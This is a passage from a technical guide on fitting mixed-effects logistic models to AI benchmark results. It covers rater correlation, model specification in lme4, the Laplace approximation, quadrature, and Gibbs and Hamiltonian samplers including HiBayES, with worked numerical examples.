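Entering three raters' verdicts on one response as three rows is not enough, because the verdicts are correlated. All three raters read the same text, and if it is a lucky answer from a weak AI model, all three will tend to pass it. *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters* (2024) derives the covariance between two raters' scores of one subject when each score is the sum of the subject's quality, a rater's effect and noise. The two scores share only the quality, so their covariance equals the variance of quality between subjects, which is zero only if all subjects are equally good.

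With k raters per response and a correlation of ρ between their verdicts, n responses carry about as much information as nk/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent verdicts. For 100 responses, three raters and a correlation of 0.7, that is 125 independent verdicts. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points. Treating all 300 verdicts as independent would give 2.9, and using a single rater would give 5.0, so the second and third raters add rather little information about the AI model and are mainly useful for measuring the raters.

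A random effect for each response accounts for the part its ratings share. Estimating this effect requires at least two raters for some of the responses, and separating it from the interaction between AI model and item requires at least two responses from an AI model to the same item. When raters almost always agree, the estimated variance of the response effect becomes very large, because only extreme logits make near-perfect agreement likely. Using a single consensus verdict per response is then simpler and loses little information.

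### The full equation

With all the terms in place, the equation is

logit P(pass) = intercept + ability − difficulty + template + (AI model × item) + (AI model × template) + response − severity

and the matching call in lme4 is

```
glmer(pass ~ 1 + (1 | ai_model) + (1 | item) + (1 | template)
      + (1 | ai_model:item) + (1 | ai_model:template)
      + (1 | response) + (1 | rater),
      data = scores, family = binomial)
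```

Each term in brackets defines one set of random effects, and the colon forms every combination of two factors. lme4 adds every effect to the linear predictor, so its item effects measure easiness and its rater effects measure leniency. The analyst must reverse their signs to get difficulty and severity. Every response also needs its own identifier, because if the numbering restarts at 1 for each AI model, lme4 will treat unrelated responses as the same one.

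| Term | Name in the formula | Data that identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | ai_model | Many items per AI model, shared with other AI models |
| Difficulty | item | Several AI models per item |
| Template | template | The same items in two or more templates |
| AI model × template | ai_model:template | Several items for each combination |
| AI model × item | ai_model:item | Two or more responses by an AI model to the same item |
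| Response | response | Two or more raters per response |
| Severity | rater | Raters who score the same AI models and items |

Few evaluations provide the data to estimate all seven terms. With one run per item and an automatic scoring rule, only the terms for ability, difficulty, template and the interaction between AI model and template remain. For counts of successes, the left side of the formula becomes `cbind(successes, failures)`.

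### Fixed or random AI models

Evaluators usually choose AI models deliberately, which is an argument for treating them as fixed effects. Another argument is that a variance estimated from only a few levels is too imprecise to be of much use. With three AI raters, Kishore estimated the variance of their severities at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. With four prompt wordings, the estimate was 0.053 and the interval ran from 0.016 to 0.996. These estimates come from a linear mixed model of numerical scores, but pass/fail data are unlikely to give more precise ones because each response contains less information. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, which take little effort to write, and a fixed set of AI raters if only a few are available.

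Treating an effect as fixed limits the claim to the levels used in the study. In Kishore's design with four wordings and three AI raters, the share of variance in average scores that reflects real differences between texts is 0.93 if the raters are treated as a sample of AI raters in general. It rises to 0.98 if they are treated as fixed, because their disagreements about particular texts then count as part of what these three raters measure.

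To treat AI models as fixed effects, the analyst replaces the `1` in the formula with `0 + ai_model` and deletes `(1 | ai_model)`. The interactions with item and template can stay random. The model then estimates a separate logit for each AI model. These estimates don't shrink towards a common mean, but an AI model that passes every item, or none, gets an infinite estimate.

Random effects are necessary if the question is why some AI models do better than others. A free constant for every AI model would absorb all the differences between them, so the effects of size and training method could not be estimated. Random effects can also account for similarities within families, since AI models from one developer share data and training methods. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) fitted 35 base models from nine families in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*. After they accounted for size and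 reasoning, the standard deviation was 1.31 logits between families and 0.73 between base models within a family. If the families were equal in size, the 35 base models would provide about as much information about the average ability of AI models as 11 unrelated ones.

The same choice arises for topics and benchmarks. With three or four of them, fixed effects are safer, and the results then apply to new items from those topics. With dozens, topic can become a further level above items, written (1 | topic/item), and the results can extend to new topics. Bulut used fixed effects for the 12 software repositories in SWE-bench Verified, and the repositories explained 7% of the variance in task difficulty. Including them improved AIC but not BIC, which penalizes extra coefficients more heavily. With single-run data, it is often worth adding an interaction between AI model and topic. This interaction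 is identifiable because each topic contains many items, whereas the interaction between AI model and item is not.

### Connected designs

Raters don't have to score everything, but their work has to overlap. Suppose four AI models answer the same items, and two raters produce these pass rates under two designs:

| AI model | Fails: rater 1 | Fails: rater 2 | Works: rater 1 | Works: rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
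| A | 70% | – | 70% | – |
| B | 60% | – | 60% | 40% |
| C | – | 50% | – | 50% |
| D | – | 30% | – | 30% |

In the design that fails, C's lower pass rate may mean that C is weaker than A or that rater 2 is stricter. Adding one logit to the abilities of both C and D and one logit to rater 2's severity leaves every predicted pass rate unchanged, so no amount of data from this design can show which explanation is right.

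In the design that works, both raters judge B. Rater 1 passes 60% of its answers and rater 2 passes 40%, a gap of 0.81 logits, which is the difference in severity between the raters. Adding 0.81 to the logits of C and D converts their results to rater 1's standard and gives pass rates of 69% for C and 49% for D. C is therefore about as good as A and better than B, although its raw pass rate is lower than the 60% rater 1 gave B.

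Raters and AI models form a graph, with a line between each rater and every AI model that rater has scored. Two AI models are comparable if a path joins them. The same rule applies to templates, so an evaluator who writes a different prompt for each AI model can't separate the prompt's effect from the AI model's ability.

A single link is enough in principle, but it gives an imprecise estimate of the difference in severity. If each rater scored a different 100 responses from B, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.29 logits, or 7 percentage points near the middle of the scale. That error would enter every comparison between an AI model scored only by rater 1 and one scored only by rater 2. Having both raters score the same responses reduces the error. Rater 2 might also be unusually hard on B in particular, and the data couldn't show this with only one link. It's better to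 rotate raters so that several of them score each AI model's responses.

Random effects hide the problem of a disconnected design without fixing it, as with Bulut's AI models and scaffolds. The data can't separate ability from rater severity, so the fit divides their sum in proportion to the variance components. If ability has a variance of 1 and severity a variance of 0.25, the fit attributes 80% of the unexplained difference to the AI model, whatever the true split is.

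Links are also necessary over time, since a new version of an AI judge is a new rater. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted severity, in one case by 133 points out of 1,000. Scoring the same 20 essays again with the new version was enough to detect four of the five shifts. This check requires either access to the old version or its saved scores for those essays. One provider withdrew a judge during the study, before that judge had scored any of the English essays.

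### A published specification

Multilingual GSM-Symbolic applies such an equation to 100 grade-school mathematics problems in 15 languages. Each problem has blanks for names and numbers, and filling them in gives 20 versions per language, or 30,000 questions in all. (The paper calls the problems templates, but here they are items.) Enevoldsen and colleagues ran 46 configurations of open-weight AI models, counting reasoning on and off separately, and entered the results as 69,000 counts of correct answers out of 20 instead of 1.38 million rows of one answer each.

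They fitted a crossed logistic model in lme4. Its fixed effects are the size of the AI model, whether reasoning is on, how much web text exists in the language, how far the language's grammar is from English, how efficiently the AI model's tokenizer handles the language, and several interactions. Its random effects are family, base model, configuration, language, problem, and configuration by language. Each random effect captures unexplained variation against which a related fixed effect is assessed. For example, the effect of reasoning has to be large relative to the unexplained differences between configurations, not just the noise in 1.38 million answers.

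Size had the largest effect, 1.77 logits per standard deviation. That is about 0.95 logits for each doubling of the number of parameters, enough to raise a pass rate from 50% to 72% for an AI model of average size without reasoning. One standard deviation more of web text added 0.77 logits, reasoning added 0.67, and one standard deviation more of distance from English subtracted 0.25. Because all the effects are on one scale, the report can show how much of one offsets another. For example, an AI model with 32 billion parameters did about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion did in English. Size and reasoning also narrowed the gap between languages with a lot of web text and languages with little.

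Adding the language features removed 92% of the random-effect variance between languages but only 23% of the variance in how particular AI models did in particular languages. The fitted model predicted the average difficulty of a language left out of the fit to within 3.2 percentage points, and one AI model's score in that language to within 6. Adding results on ten problems in the new language reduced the second error to 4.2 points. Some errors were far larger. Based on the features, Apertus-70B was expected to score 75% in English, but it scored 23%.

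The equation has no interaction between problem and language, so it assumes that a problem is equally hard, relative to the others, in every language. Enevoldsen and colleagues tested that assumption and found it false. When they added the interaction, its standard deviation was 0.92 logits, more than three times that of the language effect, and AIC improved by roughly 100,000. Their main conclusions held, with standard errors only 5% larger. They kept the original specification to avoid choosing one after seeing the results, but they recommend including the interaction in future work.

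There is also no interaction between AI model and problem, although 20 answers per cell would be enough to estimate one. The 20 versions of each problem make a score only slightly more precise. With 100 problems, an AI model's accuracy in one language had a standard error of 2.3 points when used to estimate its accuracy on new problems of the same kind. More versions of the same problems could reduce that error by at most 3.4%, while halving it would take about 400 problems.

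The equation has no rater term because a program checked the final answer. The program still had the same effect as a rater with uneven severity, because it marked a response wrong if it couldn't find an answer in the requested format. AI models followed the format in 94.5% of responses in German but only 77.1% in Marathi, so part of a language's measured difficulty comes from models not following the format instruction.

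## How the Laplace approximation fits the model

A program that fits a mixed model has to evaluate the marginal likelihood for every set of fixed effects and variance components it tries. This likelihood is an integral with no formula. The Laplace approximation replaces the integrand with a normal curve that has the same height and curvature at the peak, because the area under a normal curve can be computed with a formula.

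### One random effect

Each item has a random effect u. As in lme4, u is added to the logit, so a positive u makes the item easier and its difficulty is −u. The item contributes the integral of f(u) over u to the marginal likelihood. Here f(u) is the probability of the item's outcomes given u, multiplied by the normal density of u with standard deviation σ.

Write h(u) for the logarithm of f(u) and û for the value of u at its peak. A second-order Taylor expansion around the peak gives

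h(u) ≈ h(û) + h′(û)(u − û) + ½h″(û)(u − û)²

The slope h′ is zero at a peak, so the middle term vanishes. The second derivative is negative there, and H = −h″(û) measures how sharply the peak curves. Taking exponentials gives

f(u) ≈ f(û) × e^(−H(u − û)²/2)

which is a normal curve centred on û with variance 1/H, scaled to the height of the peak. Its area is

∫ f(u) du ≈ f(û) × √(2π/H)

The formula multiplies the peak's height by its width, and a larger H means a narrower peak. With continuous outcomes and normal errors, h would be quadratic and the formula would be exact.

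For an item with k passes in n attempts, all with the same intercept β, the pass probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−β − u)), and the derivatives are simple:

h′(u) = k − np − u/σ²

H = np(1 − p) + 1/σ²

At the peak, the observed passes minus the expected passes equal u/σ², the term that shrinks u towards zero. H is the sum of a data term and a term from the normal distribution of item effects. An attempt adds the most to H when p is 0.5 and very little when p is near 0 or 1.

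### An item with no successes in eight attempts

*A reproducible, diagnostic-guided hybrid Laplace workflow for generalized linear mixed models* (Hamasha, 2026) measures the error of the Laplace approximation in several cases. In one of them, an item has no successes in eight attempts, the trial intercept is −4 (a success rate of 1.8% on a typical item) and σ is 3.

The peak is where −8p − u/9 = 0. Newton's method finds it by repeatedly dividing the slope by the curvature and moving that far. At u = 0 the slope is −0.144 and the curvature 0.252, so the first step goes to −0.570. The next two steps reach −0.667 and −0.669, and after that the value no longer changes in the third decimal. At the peak p is 0.93%, and H is 0.074 from the data plus 0.111 from the normal distribution, or 0.185. The logarithm of the approximate likelihood then has four terms, since the factors of 2π cancel:

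| Term | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the outcomes | 8 log(1 − p) | −0.0747 |
| Penalty for the size of the effect | −û²/(2σ²) | −0.0249 |
| Spread of the random effects | −log σ | −1.0986 |
| Width of the peak | −½ log H | +0.8443 |
| Sum | | −0.3539 |

The sum corresponds to a probability of 0.702. Numerical integration gives the true value, 0.670, so the approximation is nearly 5% too high, and its logarithm is too high by 0.047.

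The error arises because the integrand is lopsided. This table gives its height as a share of the peak, with distances in standard deviations of the fitted normal curve (2.33 logits):

| Distance from the peak | Normal curve | Integrand, harder side | Integrand, easier side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.002 |

At the integrand's peak, the probability of eight failures is already 93%. A harder item can raise it only to 100%, so on the harder side the integrand falls about as slowly as the normal distribution of item effects, which has a standard deviation of 3. On the easier side, the probability of eight failures drops quickly, to 1 in 256 for an item with a 50% success rate. The normal curve that the Laplace approximation fits to the integrand is symmetric, so it is too low on the harder side and too high on the easier side. Here the excess is larger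 than the shortfall.

Hamasha computed the error for every possible number of successes in four, six and eight attempts. It ranged from 0.028, for four successes in eight, to 0.059, for none in four. An error that was the same at all parameter values would shift the whole log-likelihood up or down without moving its peak. Ogden (2013), in *A sequential reduction method for inference in generalized linear mixed models*, notes that differences in the approximate log-likelihood between nearby parameter values tend to be much more accurate than the log-likelihood itself. The differences still contain some error. With σ at 1 instead of 3, the error for the item with no successes in eight would be only 0.009, so the error depends on σ and can bias its estimate.

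The integrand gets closer to normal with more data. In *nAGQ*, a message to a mailing list for mixed-model users, Bates (2024) judged the Laplace approximation "more than adequate" for a data set with 500 yes/no observations in each group. A benchmark with 500 items provides that many observations for each AI model's ability. An item that 20 AI models have each tried once has only 20 observations, so the approximation is usually weaker for item difficulties than for abilities.

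### All the random effects together

With many random effects, u becomes a vector and H a matrix of second derivatives, but the derivation is the same. In the notation of Kündig and Sigrist (2025), in *Scalable Krylov Subspace Methods for Generalized Mixed-Effects Models with Crossed Random Effects*, with the signs reversed to give the log-likelihood, the result is

log L ≈ log P(data | û) − ½ûᵀΣ⁻¹û − ½ log det Σ − ½ log det H

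H = Σ⁻¹ + ZᵀWZ

The four terms correspond to those in the single-item table, in the same order. Σ is a diagonal matrix that holds the variance of each random effect. Z has one row per response and one column per random effect, with a 1 wherever the effect applies to the response. W is a diagonal matrix with p(1 − p) for each response, computed at the peak. The determinant of H takes the place of the single curvature, and a larger determinant means a smaller volume under the peak.

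lme4 rearranges the formula slightly. As Ly and colleagues describe, it divides every random effect by its standard deviation, so that all of them have a variance of 1, and puts the standard deviations into Z instead. The two determinants merge into one, and the formula no longer contains Σ⁻¹. This matters when the best estimate of a variance component is exactly zero, because Σ then has no inverse.

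### Two loops

The program has to find û before it can evaluate the formula, and û changes whenever the fixed effects or variances change. The algorithm is therefore a loop inside another loop:

1. The outer optimiser proposes values for the fixed effects and variance components.
2. The inner loop finds û for those values. From the current u it computes p for every response, forms H, and moves to u + H⁻¹[Zᵀ(y − p) − Σ⁻¹u], where y holds the outcomes. It repeats this until u stops changing.
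3. The program evaluates the approximate log-likelihood at û.
4. The outer optimiser uses the result to propose new values, and the cycle repeats until it finds no further improvement.

The expression in square brackets in step 2 is the slope, so this is Newton's method again, with matrices. For pass/fail data with a logit, the function has a single peak, so the inner loop can't converge to the wrong one. It can still overshoot, in which case lme4 halves the step until the fit improves. The inner loop in lme4 is called penalized iteratively reweighted least squares because each step solves a least-squares problem with W as the weights.

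The outer loop has far fewer unknowns than the inner loop. For Bulut's 166 runs on 500 SWE-bench tasks, a Rasch model with random runs and random tasks has 666 random effects but only three outer parameters: the intercept and two standard deviations. If the runs are fixed effects instead, the model has 167 outer parameters. The larger number matters in lme4 because its default optimisers (BOBYQA, then a version of Nelder-Mead) use only the function's value, not its slope, so they have to find which way is uphill by trying points in many directions.

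### The matrix that takes most of the time

Both loops use H. The inner loop solves a system of equations with it at every step, and computing the log-likelihood requires its determinant. Kündig and Sigrist identify these operations as the most computationally demanding part of fitting a model with crossed effects.

Many of the entries in H are zero. The entry for two random effects is the sum of p(1 − p) over the responses that involve both. An AI model and an item share a response, but two AI models or two items never do, so their entries are zero. If each of 166 runs attempted all 500 tasks, about 38% of the 443,556 entries are nonzero. Template or rater effects add further rows and columns.

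Programs usually compute the Cholesky factorization H = LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular. Triangular systems are easy to solve because each equation introduces only one new unknown. The log-determinant of H is also easy to compute, as twice the sum of the logarithms of L's diagonal entries.

The order of the rows affects how much arithmetic factoring takes. Factoring works like eliminating variables from a set of equations. Removing one random effect links all the effects that shared a response with it, which fills in entries that used to be zero. Removing the 500 tasks first fills in only the 166-by-166 block for the runs. Removing the runs first fills in the 500-by-500 block for the tasks and takes about five times as much arithmetic. lme4 therefore reorders the rows before factoring.

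With the better ordering, one factorization for Bulut's data takes about eight million multiplications, which a laptop does in milliseconds. Fitting the model repeats the factorization for every inner step of every outer trial. The number of multiplications can rise with the cube of the number of random effects, so very large data sets need other numerical methods.

### Adding points: adaptive quadrature

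Adaptive Gauss-Hermite quadrature corrects the Laplace approximation by computing the ratio of the true integrand to the Laplace normal curve at several points. It then multiplies the Laplace result by a weighted average of these ratios. With only one point, at the peak, the ratio is 1, so the result is the Laplace approximation.

Ly and colleagues list the points and weights for the five-point rule. Applied to the item with no successes in eight attempts, the rule gives:

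| Distance from the peak | Weight | Ratio t |
|---|---|---|
| −2.86 | 0.011 | 3.34 |
| −1.36 | 0.222 | 1.23 |
| 0 | 0.533 | 1.00 |
| +1.36 | 0.222 | 0.40 |
| +2.86 | 0.011 | 0.00 |

The weighted average is 0.932, which lowers the estimate from 0.702 to 0.654. The true value is 0.670, so using five quadrature points halves the error in the logarithm and turns an overestimate into an underestimate. With 15 points, Hamasha found an error of 0.00025. An evaluator who uses quadrature should increase the number of points until the estimates stop changing.

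Some data need this extra accuracy. Ly and colleagues consider quadrature necessary for reliable results in a trial of treatments for toenail infection, which has only about 6.5 yes/no observations per patient. By contrast, their example of a survey of disease in cattle herds has integrands very close to normal curves.

Stringer (2024) explains in *Exact Gradient Evaluation for Adaptive Quadrature Approximate Marginal Likelihood in Mixed Models* that a d-dimensional integral with k points in each dimension requires k^d function values. This takes little computation if the likelihood splits into many small integrals, like the trial's one-dimensional integral for each patient. Crossed effects prevent this split. Ogden draws a graph with a line between any two random effects that affect the same response, and the integral splits only if the graph has separate pieces. In a complete response matrix,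 the lines connect all the abilities and difficulties into one piece.

The integral can be partly simplified, but not enough to compute it on a grid. If the abilities were known, each item's outcomes would depend only on its own difficulty, so the integral over the 500 difficulties in Bulut's data would separate into 500 one-dimensional integrals. The program would have to repeat these for every combination of abilities, and with five grid points for each of the 166 abilities, there are about 10^116 combinations.

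Treating AI models as fixed effects removes this obstacle. The abilities are then outer parameters, with one value each per trial, and only the one-dimensional integrals over items remain. lme4 can fit that version with quadrature:

```
glmer(cbind(successes, failures) ~ 0 + ai_model + (1 | item),
      data = scores, family = binomial, nAGQ = 15)
```

In lme4, the `nAGQ` argument sets the number of quadrature points, and its default of 1 gives the Laplace approximation. Refitting the model with more points shows how much the approximation changes the estimates for that dataset. lme4 allows more than one point only if the formula has a single random intercept, so this check is not possible if the formula also has a random effect for templates, raters or an interaction.

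### Cutting corners: penalized quasi-likelihood and nAGQ = 0

Penalized quasi-likelihood (PQL), an older method that Breslow and Clayton described in 1993, simplifies the Laplace formula further. The weights in W depend on the fixed effects through p, but PQL ignores this dependence when it estimates the fixed effects. The determinant of H then doesn't affect those estimates, so the program can find the fixed and random effects together by maximizing only the fit to the outcomes minus the penalty. To estimate the variances, PQL replaces the outcomes with a linear approximation and fits an ordinary linear mixed model to it. It alternates between these two steps until the estimates converge.

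The shortcut discards much of the evidence from the item with no successes, whose eight failures favor a lower intercept. At an intercept of −4, the item's exact log-likelihood falls by 0.164 per logit as the intercept rises. The Laplace approximation gives a fall of 0.192, and PQL gives 0.074, less than half the exact value. PQL counts only the expected number of successes at the peak, 8 × 0.0093. It leaves out the change in the peak's width, which has the larger effect for this item.

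lme4 offers a similar shortcut through `nAGQ = 0`. The inner loop then finds the fixed effects along with the random effects, as in PQL, but the outer loop still uses the Laplace formula to choose the variances. By default, lme4 runs this version first to get starting values and then does the full Laplace fit. Setting `nAGQ = 0` stops after the first stage. With Bulut's 166 runs as fixed effects, the outer optimiser would have one parameter to search over instead of 167.

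That makes `nAGQ = 0` useful for trying out different equations on a large response matrix. The reported estimates should come from the full fit, especially when success rates are low, because the fixed-effect estimates from `nAGQ = 0` have the same weakness as those from PQL.

### What the software returns

After fitting a model, lme4 prints the fixed effects with their standard errors, the variance components, the log-likelihood and the AIC. It omits standard errors for the variance components because the usual normal approximation is often poor for them.

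The function `ranef()` returns the conditional modes of the abilities, difficulties and other random effects, which are the values in û at the final estimates. Each mode has a conditional standard deviation, the square root of the matching diagonal entry of H⁻¹. For the item with no successes, the conditional mode is −0.67 and the standard deviation is 1/√0.185, or 2.33.

A mode is the most probable value and can differ from the average. Given this item's eight failures, its average effect is −1.48 by numerical integration. An interval based on the normal curve also sets the upper limit on the item's success rate too high, and that is the limit that matters for safety. Adding 1.96 standard deviations to the mode gives a limit of 47%, whereas the exact distribution of the effect gives about 14%. The difference would be much smaller for an ability estimated from hundreds of mixed passes and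 failures.

The conditional standard deviations also treat the fixed effects and variance components as known. Kristensen (2025), in *Template Model Builder*, the manual for the engine that glmmTMB runs on, gives an approximation that includes their uncertainty:

variance of the error in û ≈ H⁻¹ + J V Jᵀ

V is the covariance matrix of the estimated fixed effects and variance parameters, and J measures how much each conditional mode changes when one of these parameters changes. lme4 computes its conditional standard deviations from H⁻¹ alone.

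Simply adding the missing part is sometimes wrong. For an item with four successes in eight attempts and σ again equal to 3, if the estimated intercept is 0.10 too high, the item's estimated effect is about 0.095 too low. The item's logit is the sum of the two, so it barely changes. A standard error for the item's success rate therefore needs the covariance between the intercept and the effect. Since January 2025, lme4 has provided this covariance through `vcov(fit, full = TRUE)`, although the matrix still treats the variance components as known.

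The same issue affects comparisons between AI models. If two AI models answered the same items, errors in the estimated difficulties shift both ability estimates in the same direction and largely cancel in the difference. `ranef()` gives the variance of each ability but not their covariance, which is in the joint covariance matrix. Adding the two variances without accounting for the covariance makes the difference look less certain than it is.

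A fit without warnings may also have had fewer checks than the user expects. Since December 2025, lme4 has skipped its derivative-based convergence checks by default for data with more than 10,000 rows. Bulut's response matrix has 83,000 cells, so with one row per response it would exceed that limit.

### lme4 and glmmTMB

The R package glmmTMB also fits mixed models by the Laplace approximation and accepts lme4's formula syntax, so an evaluator can often switch by changing the function name from `glmer` to `glmmTMB`. The main difference is in the outer loop, where glmmTMB computes the slope of the approximate log-likelihood by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to every arithmetic operation in the calculation (Brooks, Bolker and colleagues, 2026, *Generalized Linear Mixed Models using Template Model Builder*). The slope gives the optimiser the uphill direction for all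 parameters at once, so glmmTMB should have an advantage when there are many fixed effects. For very large numbers of fixed effects, it has a `profile` option, which Ly and colleagues describe as the same approximation as `nAGQ = 0`.

glmmTMB also has features that lme4's `glmer` lacks. It accepts prior distributions for the parameters, and it can use restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which averages over the fixed effects as well as the random effects when estimating variances. *Restricted maximum likelihood estimation in generalized linear mixed models* (2024) explains that glmmTMB does this by applying the Laplace approximation to the larger integral. REML is worth considering when every AI model has its own fixed effect, because ordinary maximum likelihood makes no allowance for the number of fixed effects and tends to underestimate variances. For adaptive quadrature, an evaluator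 has to return to lme4 or use another package.

If lme4 and glmmTMB give clearly different estimates for the same equation, at least one optimiser has probably stopped too early. If they agree, the optimisers have probably found the right peak of the approximate likelihood. But both packages use the same approximation, so their agreement is not evidence that the approximation is accurate.

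## Choosing between Laplace, Gibbs sampling and other fitting methods

Checking the Laplace approximation requires a method that doesn't use it, and Gibbs sampling is the classic choice. It is a Bayesian method, so it starts from a prior distribution for each unknown, which describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. Combining the priors with the data gives the posterior distribution, and the sampler produces thousands of random draws from it. The spread of the draws for any quantity, such as an ability or a variance component, shows how uncertain that quantity is.

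### How a Gibbs sampler works

A Gibbs sampler draws one group of unknowns at a time and holds the others at their current values. For a Rasch model with random abilities and difficulties, one round has four steps:

1. Draw the intercept, given the abilities and difficulties.
2. Draw each ability, given the intercept and the difficulties.
3. Draw each difficulty, given the intercept and the abilities.
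4. Draw the two variance components, given the abilities and difficulties.

The crossed structure that makes the marginal likelihood so hard to compute causes no trouble in step 2. Once the difficulties have values, each ability depends only on its own AI model's responses. With continuous scores and normal errors, the ability then has a normal distribution with

mean = n / (n + s²/σ²) × average residual

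variance = 1 / (n/s² + 1/σ²)

Here n is the AI model's number of responses, s² the error variance and σ² the variance of the abilities. The residual is the score minus the intercept plus the difficulty. The fraction n / (n + s²/σ²) produces the shrinkage. With pass/fail outcomes, the distributions in steps 1 to 3 are not normal. Pólya-Gamma augmentation makes them normal by drawing an extra random weight for every response in each round and conditioning on these weights.

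### Why it slows down

If every ability rises by 0.5 and the intercept falls by 0.5, every predicted pass rate stays the same. Only the assumption that abilities have a mean of zero limits such a shift. Bulut's SWE-bench data has 166 AI models, each answering 500 items. If the ability variance is 1, the models' average ability can plausibly vary with a standard deviation of 1/√166, or 0.078. A Gibbs sampler has to explore that range, but it can't move the abilities and the intercept together. At each step, the current intercept fixes the average ability to within about 0.007. The steps are therefore about 11 times smaller than the range, and a random walk needs about 11² of them to cover it. Average difficulty has the same trade-off with the intercept.

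Papaspiliopoulos, Roberts and Zanella (2018), in *Scalable inference for crossed random effects models*, derive the exact number for a complete response matrix with normal errors and known variances:

rounds per roughly independent draw = 1 + nσ²/s²

The formula applies to each set of random effects separately, and the largest result determines how many rounds are needed. A pass/fail response carries about as much information as a continuous score with an error variance of 1/(p(1 − p)), which is at least 4. The sampler would therefore need up to 126 rounds per independent draw on Bulut's data. Effects with fewer levels require more rounds because each level has more responses. If the same 83,000 responses were divided equally among four prompt templates whose effects had a variance of 0.25, the number would rise to about 1,300.

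In a matrix with as many AI models as items, n is the square root of the total number of responses N. The number of rounds then grows as √N and the work per round as N, so the total computation grows as N^(3/2), the rate that Ghosh, Hastie and Owen (2021) give in *Backfitting for large scale crossed random effects regressions*. With a hundred times as much data, the computation takes a thousand times as long. Benchmarks often grow by adding items while the set of AI models stays fairly fixed. In that case n grows in proportion to N, and the computation for Gibbs sampling grows as N².

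### The collapsed sampler

Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues fix this with a small code change. Before drawing the abilities, their collapsed sampler draws a new intercept from its distribution averaged over all possible abilities, so the current abilities no longer limit how far the intercept can move. It then draws the abilities given that intercept, and repeats the procedure for the difficulties. In a complete matrix with normal errors and known variances, every round gives an independent draw.

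They tested both samplers on 73,421 student ratings of university lectures. With random effects for students and lecturers, the plain sampler needed 69 rounds per independent draw and the collapsed one 8. With students and 14 departments, the numbers were 5,246 and 5. They then treated the variances as unknown and used five sets of random effects. The table converts their results into the time needed for 1,000 effective draws (as much information as 1,000 independent draws) of the slowest quantity:

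| Method | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Plain Gibbs | 4 hours |
| Collapsed Gibbs | 7 minutes |
| Hamiltonian sampler in RStan | 3.5 hours |
| lme4, for a single fit without draws | 41 seconds |

The proof that the collapsed sampler stays fast requires normal errors, known variances and the same number of responses for every level of an effect. If the matrix has empty cells, the proof also covers only two sets of random effects. Ghosh and colleagues call the equal-counts condition "extremely stringent" because it practically requires a designed experiment. The condition is a serious limitation for film or shopping data, but much less so for benchmarks, because a complete response matrix meets it automatically.

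In an incomplete matrix, the sampler's speed also depends on how well the items connect the AI models. A random walk can measure this by moving from an AI model to an item it attempted, then to another AI model that attempted that item, and so on. The sooner the walk's position stops depending on where it started, the better the guarantee on the sampler's speed. If two groups of AI models attempted separate sets of items, the walk never leaves the group it started in, and the sampler can slow down without limit as the data grow.

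Pass/fail data need an extension of the method, which Papaspiliopoulos and two colleagues published in 2023. *Consistent and Scalable Composite Likelihood Estimation of Probit Models with Crossed Random Effects* (Bellio, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) states that its guarantee also depends on equal counts.

### Hamiltonian samplers and HiBayES

The Bayesian tools that most analysts now use, such as Stan, PyMC and NumPyro, rely mainly on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead of Gibbs sampling. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo updates all the unknowns at once. It treats their current values as the position of a ball on a surface that is lowest where the posterior is highest. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path in small steps and takes a point on the path as the next draw. The usual version, the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), ends the path when the ball starts to turn back.

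Each step requires computing the slope of the surface, which takes a pass through all the data. On the lecture ratings, 1,000 draws took RStan 1,113 seconds and the plain Gibbs sampler 13 seconds. But RStan's draws were equivalent to about 120 independent draws of the intercept, while the Gibbs draws were equivalent to about one.

The relative speed of samplers varies from one model to another. *AI4BayesCode* (2026) tests samplers that an AI system writes from a description of the statistical model. Compared with reference samplers on six item-response models, they were up to 34 times faster on three and up to 14 times slower on the other three.

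HiBayES, from the UK AI Security Institute, is the main Bayesian framework built for AI evaluations. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) introduce it in *HiBayES* as a set of multilevel regressions fitted by NUTS in NumPyro, intended especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when a single agent task costs hundreds of dollars. The *HiBayES* software page describes a Python package that reads logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, and keeps versions of the data, fits and diagnostics so that others can audit the analysis.

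In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues estimate the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Their estimates are 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). They say that the usual standard errors are misleadingly narrow by comparison, but a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. The textbook 95% intervals for these data are 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, almost the same as the Bayesian ones. The example also has no item effects, so it doesn't test HiBayES on crossed data, although NumPyro can fit models with crossed effects.

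Their rule for declaring two AI models equivalent, that the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, is also risky. This can happen simply because one model answered very few items. A better test counts how many draws of the difference between the two models fall within a margin too small to matter.

### What sampling adds

When lme4 computes the uncertainty of an ability or difficulty, it treats the variance components as known. A sampler uses a different variance in every draw, so uncertainty about the variances carries over to the other estimates. This matters most for effects with few levels, such as Kishore's three AI raters. With the severity variance fixed at its estimate, 95% of new raters would score within 0.54 points of the average on the 0 to 5 scale. At the ends of the variance's 95% interval, that distance would be 0.28 or 4 points.

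A sampler's draws also reproduce skewed distributions. For the item with no successes in eight attempts, the Laplace approximation makes the upper limit on the success rate too high, and a sampler would avoid this without a correction.

The evaluator can also easily get an interval for a derived quantity, such as generalized accuracy, by calculating it for each draw and taking the middle 95% of the results. The share of draws in which A's ability exceeds B's is the posterior probability that A is better. Priors can also keep the estimate finite for an AI model that passes every item or none.

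### What sampling costs

HiBayES runs four chains of draws. By default, each has 2,000 warm-up draws, which only tune the sampler, followed by 2,000 to 4,000 draws for the analysis. If each draw takes 31 steps, the smaller setting requires about half a million passes through the data. A Laplace fit with three outer parameters may need around a thousand passes. Either method is practical with 83,000 responses, but with nine million, the Laplace fit could take minutes and HiBayES many hours.

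The evaluator must then check that the chains have converged. Luettgau and colleagues recommend four checks:

- There should be few or no divergences, which are steps where the simulated path became inaccurate.
- R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, should be close to 1.
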